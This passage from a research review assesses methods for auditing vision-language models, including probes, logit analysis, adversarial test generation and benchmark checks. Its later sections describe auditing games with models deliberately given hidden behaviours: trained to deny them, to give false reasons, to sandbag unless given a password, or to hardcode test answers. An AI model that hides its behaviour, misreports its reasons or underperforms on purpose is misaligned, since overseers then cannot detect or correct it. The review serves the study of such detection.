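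|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch vectors before the first layer | 0.03 | near 0 | near 0 | 57% |
| After the first layer | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 69% |
| Best layers, around 17 to 19 of 32 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Last layer | over 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 96% |
| Visual tokens entering the language model | 0.988 | 0.828 | 0.884 | 96% |

The most striking figure, 0.988, is for optical slant, which the models did not have to estimate. Optical slant is also readable after a single layer, so it may require little more than a simple measure of texture.

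The result for physical slant is weaker than it looks, because a probe could earn most of its score just by telling ridges from valleys. The probe's average error was 14.5°, which fits an $R^2$ of 0.828 only if valleys counted as negative angles, as they did in the prompts. On a balanced set of these pictures, a rule that ignores the amount of slant and answers 34° for every ridge and −51° for every valley would be off by about 10° on average and have an $R^2$ of about 0.93. In the same test on LLaVA-1.5-7B and PaliGemma-3B, the probes reached 0.890 and 0.893, so the rule scores higher than all three probes.

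The ridge-or-valley question provides better evidence, because the probe answered it correctly 96% of the time and the models about 50%. The visual tokens also contain the optical slant and the field of view, so the language model receives everything needed to work out the physical slant. However, the test pictures seem to repeat the 200 combinations of slant, field of view and fold used in training, with new dot patterns. Slants that the probe was not trained on would be a harder test.

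Fine-tuning shows that the model can learn to use this information. After three passes through 2,000 labelled pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average error fell from 48.3° to 18.9°, and after ten it fell to 5.6°, well below the two-answer rule's error. After 100 passes, the model also told ridges from valleys 96.8% of the time. But the training may instead have taught the model a new skill.

The researchers also ablated every attention head in the language model, one at a time, but no ablation made the answers vary smoothly with the slant. They conclude that the language model fails to read out the geometry. This is plausible, but they did not trace the information through the language model's layers.

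### Controls for probes

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose a model's activations contain the colours of two objects, and an auditor trains a probe to tell whether the colours match. A flexible probe can learn to make the comparison even if the model never does. The model may also compute something that none of its later layers can use, and a probe would still find it.

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, address the first problem with a random-label control. Their toolkit, VLM-Lens, extracts activations from 16 VLMs and their variants. In a demonstration, they asked eight models questions about scenes of simple shapes, such as the colour of a small cylinder, and trained probes to predict the answers from a middle layer and the last layer. Each probe was a neural network with 512 hidden units, so it could learn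 more than a linear probe. They also trained a control probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the main probe does no better than the control, its accuracy is no evidence that the activations contain the answer.

Probes on a Qwen model and on MiniCPM-o were almost perfect for many types of question. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main probe was only slightly better than the control, though the difference was statistically significant in most cases. Even a tiny difference can be significant with enough test questions, so this result is a poor basis for claiming that LLaVA has abilities its answers don't show.

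LLaVA-1.5-7B may still encode visual information despite the small margin. In the slant study, a probe on the same model's image encoder distinguished ridges from valleys 99% of the time. Sheta and colleagues averaged the activations over all input tokens, which may obscure which object has which colour.

Shuffled labels are also a limited control. They contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so a probe trained on them should score near chance however flexible it is. Comparing the main probe with this control therefore shows that the main probe beats chance, but not whether the model computed the information or the probe learned to compute it. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced random-label controls in research on language models, instead gave each word a fixed random label, which a flexible probe can memorise and reuse on new sentences. Shuffling labels also can't show whether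 a probe relies on the wording of the question, which an auditor could check by removing the picture.

The slant study reports no random-label control, but its probes on the raw patch vectors serve a similar purpose. Their scores were near zero, which shows that the regression could not estimate slant without the encoder. A comparison with an untrained encoder would be stricter, because probes can also read information from untrained activations.

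### Visual information inside the language model

Visual information can also change after it enters the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) traces it through LLaVA-OneVision 7B. In each attention layer, an image token supplies a *key*, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a *value*, the content it passes on. The researchers tested the values from every layer and head on six visual tasks, including outlining objects and matching points between pictures.

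Most of these tests need no trained probe. For example, to match a point on one animal with the same point on another, the researchers looked for the most similar value in the second picture. Without a trained probe, it is much less likely that the test is doing the task instead of the model.

The best values outperformed the visual tokens entering the language model on all six tasks. In point matching, they scored 46.1 out of 100, compared with 36.9 for the visual tokens. The values' scores are the highest across all layers and heads, so the comparison somewhat favors them. On outlining tasks, performance peaked at layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply, so an auditor who probes only the last layers could miss information that was available in earlier ones.

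The language model could not always make up for what the encoder lost in multimodal training. Before that training, the original SigLIP encoder still beat the best values on three of the six tasks. On the Art Style questions of BLINK, a visual benchmark, Liu and colleagues report that in 33.3% of cases the language model contained the right information but did not express it in the answer. These questions have two options, so random guessing would also be right on about half of the questions the model got wrong.

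### Two pathways to the answer

Even when visual information is present in one place in the language model, the model may read it from another. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank et al., 2026) distinguishes two pathways. In the *direct pathway*, the prompt's final token, from which the model predicts its answer, takes visual information straight from the image tokens. In the *text-mediated pathway*, the question tokens first collect the information, and the final token takes it from the question tokens.

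The researchers took pairs of pictures for which the same question has different answers. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced the activations of the text tokens with those recorded when it processed the second. If the answer changes to match the second picture, the model must be using information in the text tokens. As in causal tracing, they also replaced activations in single layers and measured how much each replacement shifted the probability towards the second picture's answer.

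The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer followed the replaced text tokens when the researchers replaced them in every layer. In all other cases, it followed the image tokens.

| Task | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98% | 91.4% |
| Position of one object | 0% | 89.9% |

For relations between objects, visual information moved to the text tokens in the middle layers, and replacing the image tokens after that point no longer affected the answer. A probe on late image tokens might still recover the relation from a copy that the model no longer uses. An auditor therefore has to find out which tokens matter for each task. Prompt wording also matters, because listing the possible answers shifted object recognition towards the pathway through the text tokens.

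When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct pathway, models could still perform well by using the other one. This resembles the self-repair in CLIP. Blocking a pathway can therefore show what a model is able to use rather than what it normally uses.

### Correct facts and wrong decisions

A model can also read every fact in a picture correctly but fail to combine them. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards. Each card listed an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. The models had to choose a set of items that stayed within the budgets and met all the other requirements. Each grid had exactly one valid set.

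With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about individual cards correctly in 362 of 400 grids, but it chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those 362. Random guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time, since there are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight. The much larger Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when they were shown one at a time but chose a valid set for only 19.75% of the grids. It reached 33.5% when given the same facts as text, so poor vision explains only part of the failure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the right cards 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them but chose a valid set in only 12.25% of cases, so finding the cards was not the main difficulty either.

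The researchers trained probes on the last prompt token to predict whether a given card belonged to the solution. For eight-card grids, the AUC was between 0.685 and 0.729, where 0.5 is chance, so the probes fell far short of recovering a complete hidden solution. Cheap, light cards probably belong to the solution more often, so a probe could do fairly well from the properties of individual cards, even if the model hadn't combined information across cards.

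To find out which activations affect the decision, Dai and colleagues altered one card outside the solution so that it looked attractive but was incompatible with the others. They kept cases in which the model solved the original grid but failed the altered one. Then they reran the altered grid, replacing the activations of the whole prompt at one layer with those from the original grid.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four-card grids, this restored a valid answer in 96% of cases at layer 0, 88% at layer 24 and 3% at layer 27. Activations from an unrelated grid restored a valid answer in 0% of cases at layer 0 and 2% at layer 27. Replacing only the image tokens was almost as effective as replacing all tokens at layer 0, but less than half as effective at layer 24. Replacing only the text tokens did not help in the earliest layers, but at layer 24 it had about the same effect as replacing only the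 image tokens.

The method's success at layer 0 is unsurprising, because replacing the whole prompt there is almost the same as showing the model the original picture. It fails at layer 27, probably because it never replaces the answer's own tokens, which by then have taken in information from the altered grid in all the earlier layers.

These results help locate where the decision depends on the prompt. They don't show that the failed run contained the answer, because the replacement activations came from a run in which the model succeeded. To show that, an auditor would have to recover the answer from the failed run's own activations.

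### Probing for a model's own weaknesses

If models represented their own weaknesses internally, an auditor could use a probe to decide what to test. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, looked for such representations and did not find them. They are difficult to test for because most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all of them, so a probe could predict failures from a task's general difficulty without detecting anything specific to the model.

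To separate the two, they fitted a model's accuracy $y_a$ on each kind of task $a$, and the prediction $p_a$ of that accuracy, to the average accuracy $R_a$ of other models:

$$y_a = \alpha + \beta R_a + e_a, \qquad p_a = \alpha' + \beta' R_a + d_a$$

The score is the correlation between $e_a$ and $d_a$, the parts that the other models' average does not explain. It is positive if the prediction tends to be higher where the model does better than expected from that average.

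Kim and Moon probed three open models' activations at the end of a prompt that asked how accurate the model would be on a kind of task. The probes scored −0.38, −0.24 and +0.22, none reliably above zero. For changes in image conditions, such as blur or lower resolution, a probe on GLM-4.6V-Flash scored +0.44. But probes on the other two models' activations predicted GLM's results nearly as well (+0.35 and +0.33), so the information was not specific to GLM. The probes learned from only about 23 kinds of tasks or 70 image conditions, so Kim and Moon do not conclude that the information is absent.

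The probability that a model assigns to its own answers was more informative than its stated predictions. Averaged over five questions of each kind, this probability scored +0.26 across 26 open models, compared with +0.12 for the stated predictions. An auditor can get it without access to activations if the provider reveals token probabilities. It is still a weak guide, and the other models' average accuracy was far better at identifying which tasks a model should hand to a stronger system.

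### Information in the output scores

Before choosing each token, a model gives every item in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much visual information these scores contain. They asked models questions with one-word answers, such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere, then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the picture.

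The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on scenes of simple shapes. The last row simulates a service that reveals only the 20 highest scores for each answer, as some providers do.

| Information given to the probe | Colour of the object in question | Size of that object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Activations, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
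| Top two scores | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 36 scores | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 20 highest scores per answer | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |

The scores for "yes" and "no" contained little information about the picture. The paper's text says that these scores predict the type of noise in a picture with high accuracy, but for Qwen3-VL-8B the probe was right only 37% of the time, against 33% by chance. From a few dozen scores, the probe recovered the object's colour almost as well as it did from the activations, but the activations were clearly better for recovering information about the other objects in the scene.

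Some of this information may come from the question, which often names the colour. But Fedzechkina and colleagues could also predict properties that the question did not mention, less accurately. The probes did better than chance with as few as 100 training queries and began to level off at around 5,000.

An auditor who compares a probe only with the model's written answers may overestimate the benefit of white-box access. Training the same kind of probe on the model's output scores would give a fairer comparison.

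### Evidence for a hidden capability

Before claiming that a capability is hidden, an auditor should try to elicit it in the model's ordinary answers by varying the prompt and simplifying the answer format, as the ridge-or-valley question did. Deliberate underperformance can also produce low scores, so these tests can't show why the model fails.

The probe should then stay accurate under conditions that were not in its training data and beat the simplest rule that could explain its score. For physical slant, that rule gives one fixed answer for ridges and another for valleys. If the task depends on several facts, the auditor should also check whether the probe could have combined them itself.

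The next step is to intervene where the model reads the information. For example, shifting the activations along a slant direction should move the model's answer by a matching amount, while shifts of the same size in random directions should not. Zhang and colleagues leave this experiment to future work. Without it, the probes show that information about the fold reaches the language model, but they don't show that the language model can already use it.

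The most convincing evidence is still the model performing the task on new inputs. If the auditor has to train the model to do this, a few examples are better than thousands, and the test pictures should differ clearly from the training ones. A model that could judge the slant of a brick wall after training on ten polka-dot pictures probably had most of the skill already. Training on 2,000 labelled pictures of the same kind as the test pictures makes it much harder to tell whether the model already had the skill or learned it during training.

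## Finding failures from inputs and outputs alone

A model's answers are the most direct evidence of its failures. A black-box tester needs to choose inputs likely to cause mistakes, and to tell a real mistake from an unanswerable question or a correct answer in unexpected words. Recent methods generate thousands of test questions, so other models do much of the checking. Errors in that checking make the failure counts less reliable.

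### Starting from what CLIP confuses

Two earlier methods used CLIP's vectors to choose the inputs. If CLIP gives two sentences or two pictures nearly the same vector, a system that relies on CLIP has little information with which to distinguish them. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes MultiMon (2023) as a method that mines failure patterns from existing collections of examples. MultiMon looked for pairs that CLIP confuses and had a language model generalise from them. For example, if CLIP gave nearly the same vector to "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", the language model might suggest that CLIP neglects quantities, and the tester could then try many more sentences about quantity.

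MMVP (2024), the test set used in two of the VisualScratchpad cases, applies the same idea to pictures. It is built from images that CLIP encodes similarly. According to *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the MMVP work found that VLMs struggle with orientation, viewpoint and perspective.

Both methods need the encoder's vectors, so neither is purely black-box. But CLIP is public, and anyone can try the resulting pairs on a closed model, whatever encoder it uses.

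### Training a model to write hard questions

Jain and colleagues use only the target model's answers. Their questioner, itself a VLM, receives an image and writes two questions about it. The target answers them, and a verifier model checks whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Only the questioner learns, through reinforcement learning. Its reward for a question is

$$R = \lambda_{\text{scale}}\,(\delta_{\text{emb}} + \delta_{\text{prefix}})\,V\,(1 - C) - \lambda_{\text{penalty}}\,(1 - V)$$

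where $V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 1 if the target answered correctly, and the two $\lambda$ terms are fixed weights. The $\delta$ terms reward variety. To get $\delta_{\text{emb}}$, the researchers take the most similar question about the same image that the target has already got wrong, and subtract its similarity from 1. The other term, $\delta_{\text{prefix}}$, is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words.

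With $\lambda_{\text{scale}} = 1$, a valid question that the target gets wrong scores 0.5 if its similarity to the closest earlier question is 0.7 and four stored questions begin the same way. The same question would score only 0.01 if it were repeated when 99 stored questions began that way.

The table shows results on 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target.

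| Questioner | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.73% | 32.20% | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on existing failure benchmarks | 83.86% | 37.02% | 99 |
| Repeatedly fine-tuned on its own successes | 88.37% | 38.36% | 103 |
| ConMe, a prompting method | 76.63% | 39.89% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.44% | 47.58% | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.70% | 50.73% | 109 |

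The figures 126 and 109 count the distinct skills that the questions require, such as reading a label or comparing parts. They don't count the target's mistakes, although Jain and colleagues describe the difference in their conclusion as 16% more failures. The rise in the failure rate from 39.89% to 47.58% is better evidence that training helped.

Even this rate is a poor measure of how often the model would be wrong in ordinary use. Removing both variety terms from the reward raised the failure rate to 66.70%, because the questioner kept reusing a few templates that worked. The rate also depends on the questioner. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 29.37% of the valid questions from a trained 3B questioner and 38.97% of those from a 7B one. On questions about user interfaces, its failure rate rose from 23.5% to 50.0%.

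A questioner can learn to exploit its verifier's mistakes, so the researchers used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compute the final figures. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong. Since nearly half the answers were wrong, two judges labelling them at random would agree about half the time, so 75% agreement leaves considerable doubt about any single failure.

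The questions also become more convoluted during training. One asks which traffic light is immediately to the left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. The verifier's criteria exclude compositional questions, yet the paper presents this one as a success. A wrong answer may come from difficulty with the wording as much as with the picture.

### FuzzingRL

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao et al., 2026) borrows from fuzz testing, in which software testers feed a program many varied inputs to provoke errors. Its question generator covers 24 abilities, such as counting and recognising colours, and eight ways to vary a question, such as adding a negation, a misleading hint or a hypothetical change to the scene. The generator writes several questions for each image and ability. A question scores 1 if the target model answers wrongly, 0 if correctly and −1 if nobody could answer it from the image.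 The researchers then train the generator to prefer the highest-scoring question to the lowest-scoring one.

After four rounds of training with a 7B generator, the accuracy of the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%. The researchers stopped there because further training made the questions harder for this target but no longer for other models.

During training, GPT-4o judges each answer five times. The researchers accept its label if at least four of the five judgements agree with high confidence, and otherwise a person decides. GPT-4o matched human labels in 88.12% of the confident cases and 61.14% of the others, so having people decide the others probably prevented many wrong labels.

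The researchers tried the finished generator's questions on other models and had people judge all the answers. GPT-4o answered 83.86% correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash 78.71%, Qwen3-VL-32B 73.78% and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B 67.45%. Elsewhere, the paper gives GPT-4o a failure rate of 34.47% on FuzzingRL's questions, which doesn't fit an accuracy of 83.86%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has exactly that failure rate, so the paper probably names the wrong model there.

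Some of the failures form patterns. Changing "closer to you" to "closer to the camera" could change a model's answer. Models also said "yes" too often and became much less accurate when counting more than five objects. Another question asked how many cars there would be if someone added 20 more, so a wrong answer could reflect a failure of either vision or arithmetic.

### Changing the image and the text together

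A model that changes its answer after an input is edited may still be right. If a tester alters the shading of some brown doughnuts and rewords a question about their colour, the correct answer may change too. If it doesn't, the tester still doesn't know which edit caused the failure.

Duan and colleagues' method, VLTest, runs four versions of each test: the original, one with only the image edited, one with only the text reworded, and one with both changes. It counts a *joint failure* only when the model gets the combined version wrong and the other three right. In the doughnut example from their results, the model answered "yellow" to the combined version and "brown" to the other three.

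To edit an image, VLTest encodes it as a grid of codes from a learned set, replaces the most common codes with others and decodes the grid back into an image. Encoding and decoding can distort details even without an edit, so the unedited image goes through both steps too. A judge model, Llama-4-Maverick, compares each edited input with the original to determine whether the expected answer still holds. It does this without access to the tested model's output, which it then checks separately.

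In tests of six task-specific models on matching captions, checking statements and answering questions, the judge confirmed 121,235 of 148,314 suspected failures, or 81.7%. In most of the rest, the correct answer had changed. Human annotators agreed with 89–95% of a sample of the confirmed failures, so this is the best-validated failure count here.

VLTest found 85,390 joint failures from 100 starting examples for each of the six models. That is about 142 failures per example, out of 1,000 combinations tried. Many may share a cause, so the total may overstate the number of distinct problems. A more useful result is that VLTest found at least one joint failure for 98.2% of the examples, so a correct answer on a benchmark is weak evidence that the model will answer a slightly altered version correctly.

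Duan and colleagues also asked whether the two edits interact or merely add up. For models that reveal their output scores, let $m$ be the margin by which the correct answer beats the wrong one. If the effects simply add, the margin with both edits should be

$$\tilde{m}_{\text{both}} = m_{\text{image}} + m_{\text{text}} - m_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose the original margin is 3, and each edit alone lowers it to 1. Adding the two drops predicts a margin of −1, so addition explains the failure. If each edit lowers the margin only to 2, the predicted margin is +1, and a failure would mean that the edits interact. Only 16.5% of the joint failures came from interactions. In the rest, each edit weakened the correct answer, and the two effects added up to enough to reverse it.

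### Searching for small disturbances

*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) tested whether models could still draw boxes around named objects when the image was degraded or the instructions were garbled. Its method, MoST, can add blur, fog or compression to the image, and misspellings, synonyms or irrelevant text to the prompt. An evolutionary search looks for changes that ruin the boxes while altering the image and prompt as little as possible. It runs separately on images, on prompts and on both together.

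On pictures of a single object, changing only the image caused Qwen3-VL-4B's bounding boxes to fail in 4.2% of cases, changing only the prompt in 43.2%, and changing both in 52.6%. InternVL3.5-8B was far more sensitive to image changes, which alone caused failures in 78.1% of cases.

Across the four models tested, changing both inputs rarely caused significantly more failures than changing the prompt alone, but it usually needed smaller edits to the prompt. Unlike VLTest's four versions, MoST's separate searches don't show that a particular failure required both changes.

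The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. For Kimi-VL on pictures with several kinds of object, the joint failure rate was 16% when only badly placed boxes counted, and 92% when badly formatted output also counted. A formatting error could break an application, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to detect the objects.

The researchers collected 2,976 human assessments to check that the disturbed inputs were still usable. People considered 60–76% of the inputs clear enough to attempt, depending on which model the search had produced them for, though agreement between assessors was low. On those inputs, people's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 0.47 to 0.54 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models' boxes. The models' scores are low partly because the search had selected inputs that they got wrong. The human scores show that many of the tasks were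 still possible, but some of MoST's failures probably come from inputs that people couldn't use either.

### Removing the images

A correct answer can be misleading too, if the model didn't need the image to give it. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, using MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions. MMStar's designers had tried to exclude questions that models could answer without the image. The researchers ran InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano with the images and then without them.

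The three models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image on 303 questions (20.2%). This does not mean that a fifth of the benchmark needs no vision, because every model was wrong both times on 164 of the 303. All three were right both times on only 26, and some of those may be luck, since three people guessing at random would all be right on about 23 of 1,500 such questions.

To estimate how often the accuracies would match by chance, the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions. The shuffled results matched on 17.0% of questions, which leaves an excess over chance of 3.2 percentage points. The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where a model can more easily use general knowledge in place of the picture. Questions about the broad content of a picture showed no excess.

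The experiment may miss some questions that models could answer without seeing the image. Without images, gpt-5-nano gave no readable choice 67.5% of the time, and InternVL3-8B gave none 20.5% of the time. A model that does not guess appears to depend on the image even if it could have answered without it. Leaving out gpt-5-nano raised the excess to 7.7 points.

The same audit raises doubts about MMStar's answer key. On 134 questions, all the readable answers agreed on an option that the key marks as wrong. Some of these may be labelling errors, but different models often make the same mistakes, so a person has to check each question. An auditor who relied on the key could report failures where the models were right.

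### Testing closed models

All of these tests work on models that an auditor can reach only through a provider's interface, where most activation-based methods can't be used. The results below show how many joint failures VLTest found per 1,000 combined tests on two open and two closed models.

| Model | Matching captions | Checking statements | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 169.0 | 148.2 | 249.8 |
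| Qwen3-VL-32B | 135.6 | 111.8 | 176.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 139.5 | 121.6 | 172.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 127.3 | 125.0 | 193.6 |

These figures don't rank the models, because VLTest starts only from examples that the model in question answers correctly.

Closed access also made the testing less thorough. Duan and colleagues used up to 50 combined tests per example on the closed models, compared with 1,000 on the open ones. They couldn't see how providers process images before the model receives them, so two files that looked different to the tester might have become identical inputs. The closed models changed their answers to the same input on 2.3–4.7% of the starting examples, so the researchers confirmed each failure by repeating each version five times and requiring the same verdict at least three times. The results may also no longer apply if a provider replaces the model.

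None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models available in October 2026. The closed models they tested are small or superseded, so we can't assume the failure rates hold for today's leading systems. The slant test included the more recent GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but a model could do badly on this one unusual task and still do well on everyday photographs.

### Coverage and causes

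Black-box testing measures what users experience. A wrong answer to a clear question is a failure whatever the activations look like. If a hospital tests a model on a random sample of its own scans, the failure rate estimates how the model will perform there. Adversarial searches can't provide that estimate because they select for mistakes. They are better for finding types of failure that the hospital should then look for in its sample.

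A search can find only the failures that its inputs trigger. Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used COCO photographs, which are unlikely to reveal how a model handles a scanner artefact. VLTest shrinks every picture to 256 pixels square, so its edits are poorly suited to documents or high-resolution images. Even on the same photographs, the questioners that Jain and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning missed six skills that simpler methods covered, including matching captions to images and recognising clouds. The searches of CLIP's features are an alternative for cues that no tester has thought to vary.

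Black-box tests can identify which change to an input causes a failure, but not which part of the model is responsible, which anyone repairing it would need to know. Weissl and colleagues point out that InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL have language models from the same family and use the same text tokenizer, yet respond very differently to changes in the prompt. The outputs don't explain why, and the researchers suggest studying the models' internal representations to find out.

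## Comparing the two approaches on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can use auditing games to score black-box and white-box tools against a known answer. The main comparisons of this kind (AuditBench, Pando and a game about sandbagging) use text models. The closest equivalent for images is research on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. That research is narrower because it tests detectors rather than auditors.

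### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others show up only in the right context. One of these is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations in which the assistant shows it, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

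The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools change how the model produces text. *Prefilling* fixes the first words of its answer, *user sampling* makes it write the user's next message, and *text completion* has it continue a passage outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. A fourth tool supplies conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. The five white-box tools are SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions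 about another model's activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of models. Among models given the weaker training against confessions, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, while success stayed at about 34% on those trained on conversations. Among models given the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. Over all 56 models, these changes roughly cancel out.

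Results varied widely between the tools behind these averages. In the group where white-box tools helped, steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Six of these are in the group where the tools helped, and the published results seem to include them, which may account for some of the gain. But the other six are in the group where success stayed flat, so tuning can't fully explain the gain.

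The black-box tools' lead also varies with how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two document-trained groups, but on an average of about 31% for conversation-trained models. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will naturally show it when continuing documents. On the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confessions, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

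These tools are black-box in that they don't examine the model's activations. But prefilling and text completion require control over the exact text the model receives, which a provider's chat service may not allow, so an outside auditor could have less access than the black-box agent in this experiment.

### Clues that the auditor doesn't use

For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed them up with questions about policy. Three other methods did better without an SAE. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion succeeded in 15 each.

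No white-box tool helped with the model that was positive only to Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to write the user's message, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used this to decide what to test.

Evidence from a tool doesn't always lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. Its active SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked only general coding questions. In two thirds of the runs that offered the unscaffolded text-completion tool, agents never called it. A low score can therefore result from a poor agent as well as a poor tool, and a more capable agent might make better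 use of the same features.

### Pando

White-box tools have little to add if the model will explain its behaviour truthfully. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied whether models did so. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten named fields. A rule might be to answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. One third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, one third learned to give a false rule based on different fields, and one third received no training in giving reasons.

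The auditor saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions.

| Information beyond the ten examples | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
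| The reason the model gives when prompted | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Vote among decision trees | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

When the model gave true reasons for its behaviour, asking it for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When it gave false reasons or none, gradients were the most useful, especially relevance patching, a refined kind of gradient attribution. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing made almost no difference.

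Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. The best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;\, W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount $W$ reveals about $Y$ that the examples, the explanation and the input don't already reveal. If that amount is 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information), the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the explanation already settles the answer, it is zero. An experiment in which the model would have confessed anyway therefore can't show what white-box access is worth.

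The last row of the table weakens the case for gradients. The voting program searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote, without using the model's internals. For models with false reasons, it did as well as relevance patching. It had an advantage because it searched only for decision trees and every hidden rule was one, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, an auditor with a good guess about the form of a rule might gain as much from better analysis of the outputs as from internal access.

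In one of the three scenarios, though, the gradient-based tools' scores did reflect whether the rule used a field. Use by the rule explained an extra 55.5% of the variance in scores for relevance patching and 19% for plain gradients, but at most 2.3% for the other tools. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. Probe results are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a model can encode information without using it.

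Pando's SAE result may not apply to the melanoma audit's method, even though both ranked SAE features by gradient. Pando used published Gemma SAEs trained on the original model, before the researchers trained the hidden rules into it, so the SAEs may have lacked features that separate a used field from an unused one. Dreyer and colleagues trained their SAE on the model they were auditing. Plain gradients were also easier to interpret in Pando than they would be on a photograph. Each Pando input had ten named fields, so a large gradient pointed the auditor directly to a concept. On a photograph, it points to a patch of pixels, and someone still has to work out what about those pixels mattered.

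### The sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a human red team produced five models, and a human blue team had to say which ones were underperforming. Two of the models did worse on some tests than they could, and showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was there. The other three did not underperform but had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion.

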